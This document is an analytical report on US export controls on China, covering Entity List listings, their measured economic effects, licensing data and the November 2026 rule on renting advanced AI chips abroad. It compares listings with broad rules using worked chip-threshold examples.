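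BIS acknowledges the extra work but argues that exporters should already be doing much of it to comply with OFAC's rules. This argument is stronger for large American companies than for others. OFAC's prohibitions apply mainly to Americans and to transactions that pass through the United States, while the EAR also apply to a distributor in Taiwan or Germany that resells American goods. Such a distributor may never have needed to trace a customer's shareholders. Even a company with a good OFAC system has to add thousands of Entity List names to the owners it screens for.

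BIS forecast that suspending the rule would save sellers only 245 license applications over the year, or about one for every 80 companies if the rule really covered 20,000 in China alone. The number may be low because many affiliates buy nothing American, but it also leaves out sellers who decide that an application is hopeless and drop the customer. The rule would work partly by discouraging such sales, though the lost revenue is also a cost.

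The best argument for the rule is that listing affiliates one at a time takes longer than registering new ones. The rule would have covered Inspur's wholly owned foreign subsidiaries as soon as BIS listed the parent, and sellers could have identified them fairly easily.

An ownership test should add only modest work for sellers of advanced chips, because the chip rules already require them to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is. It would change more for companies that sell ordinary pumps or network cables, which would have to start asking who owns their customers even though nobody is likely to smuggle their products.

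## Do listings work?

A listing can keep goods from a company, slow its technical progress, and make other companies more careful. It also gives the US government a clear violation to charge when someone supplies the company anyway. Economists have studied the sales, research and patents of listed companies, but know much less about deterrence. Nearly all the listings they have studied predate the October 2022 chip rules.

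### How much BIS lets through

A listing only imposes a license requirement, so BIS can still approve sales. Licensing data are confidential by law, but BIS gives them to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee on request, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). Much of what the public knows about licensing comes from data the committee then released.

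The figures for Huawei and SMIC cover just over five months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) gives the approvals, and JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* adds the refusals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) covers all listed Chinese companies in early 2022. The South China Morning Post counts 192 licenses for those companies in that period. The six-year total is from Tom's Hardware's *$335 billion in exceptions granted for sanctioned Chinese companies*, and the latest figures are from BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*.

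| Period | Listed buyers | Licenses approved | Value | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021 | Huawei | 113 | $61.4 billion | 2 denied, 48 returned without action |
| November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021 | SMIC | 188 | Over $41 billion | 1 denied, 17 returned without action |
| January 3 to March 31, 2022 | All in China | 192 | Over $23 billion | 8% denied |
| 2018 to 2023 | All in China | Not given | $335 billion | Not given |
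| Biden administration | All | Over 2,100 | Not given | Not given |
| Second to fourth quarters of 2025 | All | 16 | Not given | Not given |

The dollar values overstate the trade. Exporters estimate the value when they apply, and BIS told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that companies do not fully use a substantial number of licenses. The approval rates are also misleading, because most companies don't apply if they expect a refusal. BIS returns an application without action when, for example, the seller left out information or asked for the application back because BIS seemed likely to refuse it.

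Even so, the amounts are large, with Huawei and SMIC accounting for about 30 percent of the six-year total in just over five months. Much of this followed from the milder terms of their entries, which allowed case-by-case review of less advanced goods. A letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) cites a Reuters report that BIS also approved chips for Huawei's car components, such as video screens. The Commerce Department defended the 2022 approvals as mostly low-technology items that posed no significant security concern. If that is right, many of the licenses don't show that the listings failed, because BIS never meant to stop those goods.

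BIS has become much stricter since then. It revoked eight Huawei licenses in 2024. The Biden administration approved an average of about 130 licenses a quarter for listed companies, compared with about five in the last three quarters of 2025. BIS says these later approvals were for unusual situations, such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The annual report presents the drop as a correction of the previous administration's "rubber-stamping", but without the number of applications, nobody can tell how much of it came from refusals and how much from sellers no longer applying. Congress should eventually be able to check, because a law described in Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* requires yearly reports on applications involving listed parties in arms-embargoed countries, including the item, its value and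 the decision.

### Sales, staff and assets

A listed company can do badly even if its suppliers get licenses, and it can do well without licensed supplies if it finds other suppliers. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa tried to measure the overall effect using company accounts from 2012 to 2024 in Orbis, a commercial database. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

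Their method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of listing = change at listed companies − change at similar unlisted companies

If a listed company's sales fall by 10 percent while similar companies' sales grow by 20 percent, the estimated effect is a 25 percent loss (0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75). This loss is relative to what the company would probably have sold without the listing, so it may be larger than the visible fall.

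Albertson and colleagues made this comparison separately for each group of companies that BIS listed in the same year, then averaged the results. They compared each group only with companies that BIS had not yet listed, and gave more weight to those that resembled the listed ones. A comparison company's weight is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that a company with its characteristics belongs to the listed group. A probability of 50 percent gives a weight of 1, and a probability of 10 percent gives about 0.11.

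Over about five years, a listing reduced revenue by an estimated 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss was 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five, although the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. The estimated effects on profit and on solvency, a company's ability to pay its debts, were not significant. On average, the listed companies became much smaller but did not seem close to bankruptcy.

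Albertson and colleagues suggest that restricting what a company can buy reduced its sales because its products got worse without American parts, because customers took the listing as a warning, or because it could not get the inputs to fill its orders. Revenue fell sooner in electronics and computing than in other industries, but they found no significant change in assets in those two industries, possibly because of state support.

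The sample is small and excludes any company that BIS drove out of business in the first year after listing it. Of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, 149 had the required minimum of three years of accounts after the listing. The companies were also fairly small, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan and 637 employees before listing. Huawei spent about 145 times that revenue on research in 2018, so the averages are a poor guide to how a listing affects China's largest technology companies.

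Some of the measured losses may be business that moved elsewhere. Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed companies set up new related companies. If some did, the measured losses would overstate what the owners lost. Losses would also look too large if customers moved from listed companies to the unlisted rivals in the comparison, because the rivals' sales would rise as the listed companies' sales fell.

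### Why the choice of targets matters

The main weakness of these studies is that BIS doesn't choose companies at random. It lists them because they are strong, suspect, or both. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that more productive companies and those with larger government subsidies were more likely to be listed.

Comparing a listed company with a similar unlisted one can misstate the harm a listing does. If BIS lists a chip designer because it is about to become a national leader, the designer would otherwise have grown faster than the unlisted company, so the comparison understates the harm. But a company already in trouble with the US authorities when it is listed, as Huawei was in 2019, might have lost some foreign customers anyway, in which case the comparison overstates the harm.

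Researchers try to correct for this by matching companies on their industry and past accounts. Albertson and colleagues also found no large differences in trend between the two groups before the listings. These checks make the results more credible, but the End-User Review Committee may know about a military contract that does not appear in any accounts. Other policies can also affect the same companies. The October 2022 chip rule added footnote 4 to 28 existing entries, so some of the losses at companies listed in 2019 may come from that rule.

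Selection is unlikely to explain all of a 58 percent difference in revenue, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Hayakawa and Yang found much smaller effects. They studied companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and estimated that assets fell by about 6 percent in the first year. In a second test, the effect on assets was not statistically significant. These publicly traded companies were probably larger on average. The study also counted every company in a listed group as listed, although the license requirement often did not apply to subsidiaries, which probably diluted the measured effect.

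### Research and patents

*Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), a journal article by Hayakawa and Yang, found no significant change in research spending after a listing, either for companies facing a presumption of denial or for those under case-by-case review. Chinese government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 percent in the first year, which may have offset some of the damage. Companies facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies, while those under case-by-case review built up their inventories, perhaps because they feared stricter treatment later.

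Some earlier studies found that listings increase research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, estimated that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a listing, with little or negative effect on innovation output. Research intensity is research spending divided by total assets, so it also rises if assets fall. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the earlier results. They estimate that assets fell by 6 percent, which would raise the ratio by about 6.4 percent if research spending did not change, less than half the increase Hu and colleagues found.

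The evidence on patents is also mixed. In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies that had similar patent histories. Listed companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than expected, or 14.0 percent fewer after an adjustment for quality, measured by how often other patents cited a patent within three years, compared with similar patents from the same year.

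The loss came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors before the listing. By some measures, other listed companies patented more. The most innovative tenth of companies in each industry lost less. After a listing, companies worked less with American inventors and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Two other studies suggest the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* uses data from 2017 to 2022 on companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges and finds that patent applications and research input rose. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster from Peking University by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, also reports that innovation increased at listed companies. The studies cover different periods, and a company can respond to a listing by patenting more without making better products.

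None of these studies measures what BIS cares about most, such as how good a company's AI chips are or how soon it can produce them. They suggest that a listing does the most technical damage to a company that depends on American partners, and may do little to one with strong research of its own.

### Huawei, Inspur and Zhipu

Huawei's revenue kept rising after BIS listed it in May 2019, and reached 891 billion yuan in 2020. It fell to 637 billion in 2021, after BIS had cut off most chips made for Huawei abroad and the company had sold its Honor phone brand. By 2024 it had recovered to 862 billion. Tom's Hardware says car components contributed to Huawei's growth in 2023, its fastest in four years. These components mostly use older kinds of chips that the US does not restrict in general.

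Hayakawa and Yang cite Huawei as a company that responded to its listing by spending more on research. Its research budget rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. But the budget grew about 19 percent a year before the listing and 12 percent a year after it, so the figures do not show that the listing sped up Huawei's research.

Huawei's AI chips are a better test, and their supply has been limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2025. Huawei was still able to develop the chips, and BIS was concerned enough about them to warn companies in May 2025 that using them could violate export controls, as Miller & Chevalier note. The low output is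 probably due more to the controls on chip factories and their equipment than to Huawei's own listing.

The effect of listing Inspur is hard to see in its sales figures. The group's main server company, Inspur Electronic Information, was not covered when BIS listed the parent in March 2023. The server company's revenue rose from about 66 billion yuan that year to 115 billion in 2024. BIS listed the server company in March 2025, but its revenue for the first half of 2025 was about 90 percent higher than a year earlier. Chinese technology companies were buying large numbers of AI servers, and Inspur may also have been using parts it had bought before the listing. It might have sold even more without the listing.

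Zhipu has continued to release models since BIS listed it in January 2025. It published GLM-4.5 that July, with weights anyone could download, and GLM-5 in February 2026. It also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That month it released an image model, GLM-Image, which it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. It had already adapted GLM-4.6 to run on chips from Cambricon and Moore Threads. All three chip suppliers are also on the Entity List.

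Zhipu's move to Chinese chips may have little to do with its listing, because the chip rules already restricted its access to Nvidia's best products. Its record shows that a listed AI developer can still produce competitive models, but not whether those models would have been better or come out sooner without the listing.

### Do listings speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that American controls push Chinese companies to build replacements, making China a stronger competitor. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* accepts that controls have delayed projects and forced companies to use less capable technology. But it argues that companies cannot plan around American products that the next policy change may take away, so many have invested in alternatives they can control.

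Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that listed companies replace American suppliers with Chinese ones, with no significant change in their total number of suppliers (*Securing Technological Leadership?*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, 2024, revised 2025). Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the fields of listed companies. Export restrictions by China have also been followed by innovation elsewhere. Albertson and colleagues cite research showing that when China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, innovation rose in the industries outside China that used them.

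The main counterargument is that China would have built its own industry anyway, as its government had planned since 2014, and perhaps faster. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that with free access to foreign equipment, SMIC would probably have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Cao and colleagues also found that patents fell among Chinese companies in fields that use listed companies' technology, so gains elsewhere in the supply chain came with losses there.

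Both essays are mainly about export controls in general, especially on chips and chipmaking equipment. Listings should encourage self-reliance less than comprehensive rules do, because they force only the named company to look for Chinese suppliers. An unlisted Chinese company can still buy an American network switch, and often will if it is better. Listing a very large customer such as Huawei is an exception, because its orders can support a whole group of Chinese suppliers. Listings probably speed up the move to Chinese suppliers, but there is little evidence that they speed up Chinese technical progress.

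### What American suppliers lose

Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied the American companies that supply Chinese organizations on BIS's lists. They measured the effect of adding Chinese organizations to the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List, not the effect of the October 2022 chip rule or any other comprehensive rule. However, their results are often described as the cost of chip controls. Lawfare, for instance, attributes a loss of more than $150 billion in market value to "export controls on chips", apparently referring to this research.

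One study used supply chain records to find American companies that were selling to a Chinese customer when BIS added that customer to a list. For each announcement, it compared the supplier's share price with a prediction based on the general movement of the market. Across 250 such events from 2010 to 2022, affecting 156 suppliers, share prices fell 2.5 percent more than predicted within 20 days, an average loss of $857 million in market value. The study multiplied this average by the number of suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. The results were similar without the Unverified List, which is less restrictive.

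Market value reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong, but the suppliers' financial results also got worse. Compared with similar companies that exported to China, affected suppliers had 8.6 percent less revenue and 6.6 percent fewer employees. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly. Banks charged the suppliers higher interest and lent them less in term loans.

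These figures depend somewhat on which listings count. When BIS had listed a customer several times under different names, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the first listing also caused the largest fall in the supplier's share price. This removed 17 of 156 cases. They report that including those cases gives similar but less precise results.

The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the next three years, in the United States or in allied countries. But non-American companies that already supplied the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue, especially those in allied countries. When a foreign competitor takes over a sale, the American company loses revenue and the Chinese company still gets a similar product. In a summary of its licensing data, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) acknowledged that restricting goods with comparable foreign versions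 may have little strategic value and could weaken American industry.

Comprehensive rules may have larger costs, but there is less direct evidence of them. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau paper, studies how much export controls cost American exporters, but it examines the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia rather than listings.

### Do listings deter others?

Listings make American sellers more cautious. After BIS listed one of their customers, suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. These percentages come from small numbers, since the average affected supplier started only about 1.2 new relationships with Chinese customers a year across the whole sample. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that other customers would pass goods on to the listed company or be listed next.

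A listed company will find it harder to buy through an unlisted neighbor if American sellers avoid both. But many of the customers that lost their suppliers this way had probably done nothing wrong, and the sellers lost sales that BIS had not forbidden.

There is much less evidence that listings deter the Chinese companies themselves. No study cited here tests whether a company turns down military work, or a trader turns down a suspicious order, for fear of being listed. Deterrence would be hard to observe, because a deterred company would do nothing to attract attention. If the Chinese government gives listed companies larger subsidies, other companies will have less reason to fear a listing, especially those that buy little from the United States.

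### A violation to charge

Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in early 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations. Seven cases is a small number, but the finding suggests that the list is very useful to enforcement officials. Because sellers are strictly liable, BIS usually has to show only that a listed company was a party to a sale made without a required license.

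In some cases, the sale would probably have been legal without the listing. Bosch's penalty depended on Huawei being listed, because Bosch could presumably have sold the same motion sensors to an unlisted Chinese phone maker without a license. The large AI chip smuggling prosecutions, by contrast, rest mostly on the chip rules.

Enforcement is slow, so the 2026 actions mostly concern old listings. Applied Materials settled over shipments four or five years old, and Bosch's sales began in 2020. Existing entries can therefore lead to new cases for years, even if BIS adds no names.

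## What can a comprehensive rule reach that a listing cannot?

A comprehensive rule can cover a buyer that BIS has never heard of. To list a company, BIS has to know its name and gather evidence about it, but a rule on chips for Malaysia applies even to a company registered in Kuala Lumpur last week. BIS can also write rules about activities that a listing hardly affects, such as renting out computing power. But a rule burdens many harmless buyers, and chip designers and cloud companies can stay just below its published limits.

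### Performance and headquarters

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, and computers containing them, to every buyer in China. BIS justified the rule by how China uses computing power, including for surveillance and for designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, so it did not have to show that any particular buyer worked for the military.

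The rule covered a chip only if it was above a performance level and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden administration's export controls, argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed, because manufacturers could understate it or sell chips with adjustable speeds. It also argues that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using more of the weaker chips. Slowing a chip's connections would not avoid a typical Entity List entry, which does not depend on a chip's specifications.

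Neither tool could undo what Chinese chipmakers had already learned. CSIS notes that in September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone contained a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, although both companies were on the Entity List and the chip rule was almost a year old.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and adopted the performance and density thresholds it still uses. On November 17, 2023, a worldwide license requirement took effect for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. This headquarters test does much of what the Affiliates Rule was meant to do, but it is based on country rather than a list of names, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule did not affect it.

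### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS went much further in January 2025 with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It imposed a worldwide license requirement, with exceptions that depended mostly on the country. It also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

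The rule divided the world into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners in the top tier, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, to which sellers could have shipped chips under a license exception. D:5 countries and Macau made up the bottom tier. All other countries, including Singapore, India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, where BIS would have presumed approval up to a quota for each country.

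Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could have doubled it by making certain commitments to the United States. Because BIS set the quota in TPP, the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips became more powerful. It would have covered about 49,900 H100s, but only about 14,600 of Nvidia's later B300s.

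Each small buyer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies from the United States and some allied countries could have applied for a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. They would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could have put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

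The AI Diffusion Rule set a quota for Switzerland to limit how much computing power the country could accumulate, even if every buyer there was honest. No listing could have done that. The quotas also made the rule unpopular with allies and chip companies, and BIS never enforced it.

The unenforced text still left companies unsure which of the 2023 requirements remained, because the rule had rewritten parts of the older controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test as resolving an ambiguity the rollback had created. A listing carries less of this risk because BIS can remove one company's entry without changing anyone else's.

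### Loosening by rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use a comprehensive rule to relax controls for many buyers at once. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and the following month BIS began reviewing those sales case by case. BIS also names AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip eligible for this review, and that chip falls just under the total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000.

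The change applies only to chips exported from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a distributor in Singapore wants to send the same chips to China, or if a Chinese company wants them for its data center in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad. Applicants must also list the customer's remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

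In July 2026 BIS approved the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a license, according to its News and Updates page. Other sales to the country usually need a license, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS presumes approval. BIS names the approved companies in a published supplement to the EAR, so it also uses a list here, but to allow sales to the companies on it.

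### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect as an interim final rule on November 19, 2026, the day BIS published it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips.

A seller now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. The data center can be in any foreign country, including an ally such as Japan. The requirement covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth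 memory sold separately. BIS will review applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

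The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center operator in Germany buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Germany that needs a license. The operator must get the license even if it had no part in the original import. Sellers that ship without a license must now warn their customers about this obligation. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the license requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign-made goods does not exempt them.

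BIS also counts indirect access. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, this includes a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a D:5 company or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". A French developer that trains a model on a large cluster in France and sells it to a Chinese retailer might therefore make the data center subject to the requirement, even though no Chinese company has used the cluster.

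A seller can show that it lacked knowledge by collecting the data center's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data center refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center that has promised its customers confidentiality may therefore lose its chip supply even if none of them is Chinese. BIS also reserves the right to tell individual companies that particular shipments need a license, as it does in an is-informed letter.

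An exclusion covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition leaves out any system that generates new content. The seller must also report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping app can therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia to rank its products, but it loses the exclusion if it uses some of them to write product descriptions.

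Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies promptly and is still waiting for a decision on February 17.

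### How much is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips. For the H100 this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so the 758th H100 takes a data center over the limit. Most of the figures in the table are from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the A100 row uses the same method.

| Chip or system | TPP of each | Number that exceeds 12 million |
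|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

At about $25,000 each, 758 H100s cost about $19 million. They fit in 95 servers that together draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The 758-chip threshold is also less than half the annual allowance for small buyers under the Diffusion Rule.

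TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite getting about 45 times as much computing.

Law firms also describe the threshold slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power supplied to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A cloud provider with ten Chinese clients renting 100 H100s each would need a license if BIS adds the clients together, but would be far below the threshold if BIS counts each one separately.

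### Five countries, chip designers and repeal

The November rule requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45. BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser.

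BIS will review these applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under the EAR, and has threatened to add their companies to the Entity List.

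Sellers that rely on the exemption for American companies must report to BIS every month. The reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. They are due on the first business day of the next month.

BIS tightened the rule for chip factories that it had issued with the Sophgo listings. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and it now has fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer has ties to one of the restricted countries, including the five new ones. The factory also needs a license to send a controlled AI chip anywhere if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" by BIS's standards.

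BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its control on model weights and its exceptions for allies and small buyers.

### Was renting already restricted?

BIS claims that some rentals had needed a license since 2023, based on the wording of the headquarters test, which restricts advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS argues that this wording includes chips sent to someone else on such a company's behalf, and so covers a Chinese company that uses more than half of a foreign data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

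National Law Review calls this reading retroactive. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and in 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on it. Data centers in Southeast Asia then bought large numbers of chips, believing they could rent them to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "contestable".

The main evidence against BIS already having authority over remote access is its own earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes that position as nearly twenty years old. BIS also supported a bill to give it this authority, which is hard to explain if it already had it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls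 Compliance Programs* explains that the gap many people saw in BIS's powers helped move the bill through the House.

BIS can answer part of this because its advice was about the service of renting out computing power, while the 2023 requirement applies to the sale of chips. A seller that ships 5,000 H100s to Malaysia for a cluster that a Chinese company ordered and will use alone can reasonably be read as exporting them "for" that company, even though the rental is only a service. The argument is much weaker for a data center that bought chips for general use and later found that a Chinese customer was renting 55 percent of them. The phrase "for an entity" does not imply a 50 percent limit, and a company facing a penalty could argue that it had no fair warning.

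The older requirement also matters for small data centers. Suppose one has 500 H100s and rents all of them to a Chinese company. The chips total about 7.9 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading they needed a license because the Chinese company is the only user.

### Four buyers

The table compares how an Entity List entry and the November 2026 rule apply to four buyers. It leaves out the older chip rules, which already require a license for advanced chips going to China or to companies with a Chinese parent.

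| Buyer | Listing alone | November 2026 rule alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese chip designer, with footnote 4 | **License** for nearly all chips that foreign factories make for it, and for ordinary American goods | **License** for its advanced AI chips only | **License** for all of these. The rule also covers unlisted designers who order advanced chips for it. |
| New Singapore shell with a listed Chinese parent | **Usually none**, until BIS finds the shell and lists it | **License** for all advanced chips, even if the seller does not know who owns the shell | **License** for advanced chips. The shell can still buy ordinary servers. |
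| Malaysian data center renting to a listed Chinese company | **Usually none** for the rental | **License** for new chips, and for rentals above 12 million TPP | **Same as the rule alone.** Smaller rentals usually remain possible. |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | **None** | **No license** for new chips if the seller reports them. **License** for rentals above 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. | **Same as the rule alone** |

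A listing is most effective against the chip designer, because footnote 4 also covers simple chips that the November rule does not. When BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads, it stated that foundries would also need a license for parties acting on the two companies' behalf, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But a foundry can hardly know that an unfamiliar customer is acting for a listed company, as TSMC found with Sophgo. The November rule makes the foundry check whether the designer is approved or authorized, so an unknown company cannot order chips covered by the rule without a license.

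The rule also burdens other designers. Holland & Knight notes that a company headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, because that status is open only to companies headquartered in Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries. Unless BIS has already approved it, an Israeli start-up that has never sold to China needs a license before its foundry can ship its advanced chips.

The Singapore shell is the strongest case for a comprehensive rule. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a seller who checks the shell's name against the Entity List will find nothing. Under the country requirement, the seller needs a license almost regardless of who owns the shell. BIS presumes denial if the shell discloses its parent in the application, and if the shell lies, BIS still has a chance to investigate before the chips leave. The parent can respond by registering its next shell in Germany,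 where a license is required only because of the Chinese parent, which the seller may not discover. The country requirement also applies to a university in Singapore with no Chinese connections, which needs the same license as the shell.

Listing a Chinese company does little to stop it from renting chips in a Malaysian data center, because no goods reach the company. Suppose the data center has 3,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a license to continue, even though the company uses only a third of the capacity and BIS's older requirement would not apply. BIS could list the data center itself, but that would also cut off supplies for its Malaysian customers, and the chips already installed would keep running.

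The rule misses customers who spread their orders across operators. If the Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centers, it would have 3,500 chips, or 55 million TPP, without any operator crossing the threshold. Splitting the chips makes it harder to train one large model, but matters much less for running existing models. If the company connected the five sites itself, BIS might count them as linked, but the operators might not know about one another.

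Under the November rule, an American cloud company can order 5,000 B300s for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But WilmerHale notes that American operators have no exception from the data center requirement. Once the company rents 223 of those B300s to a Chinese company, it needs a license. According to National Law Review, section 744.24 does not cover chips that never leave the United States, so the company could instead serve the customer from a data center in Virginia.

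The exemption for American companies may also appeal to smugglers. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer were all American companies, and a similar front could open an office in Malaysia and receive chips there without a license. The seller would have to report the shipment, so BIS would know the recipient, its stated parent and the number of chips within about a month, but the chips could be in China by then.

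## Why would an agency list companies when a broad rule stalls?

An agency that cannot get a comprehensive rule through the government can usually still list companies, which takes less work. BIS therefore plausibly turns to the Entity List when a broad rule stalls. The period from May 2025 to November 2026 is a good test, because BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and had no replacement. It added names to the list in only three of those months, September and October 2025 and November 2026.

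### What a listing saves

The length of the published texts is a rough measure of the drafting work. The December 2024 rule that created footnote 5 took up 41 pages of the Federal Register and amended 11 parts of the EAR. The September 2025 rule that listed 32 entities took up 16 pages, or half a page per entity, and amended one part. Much of that text was names and addresses.

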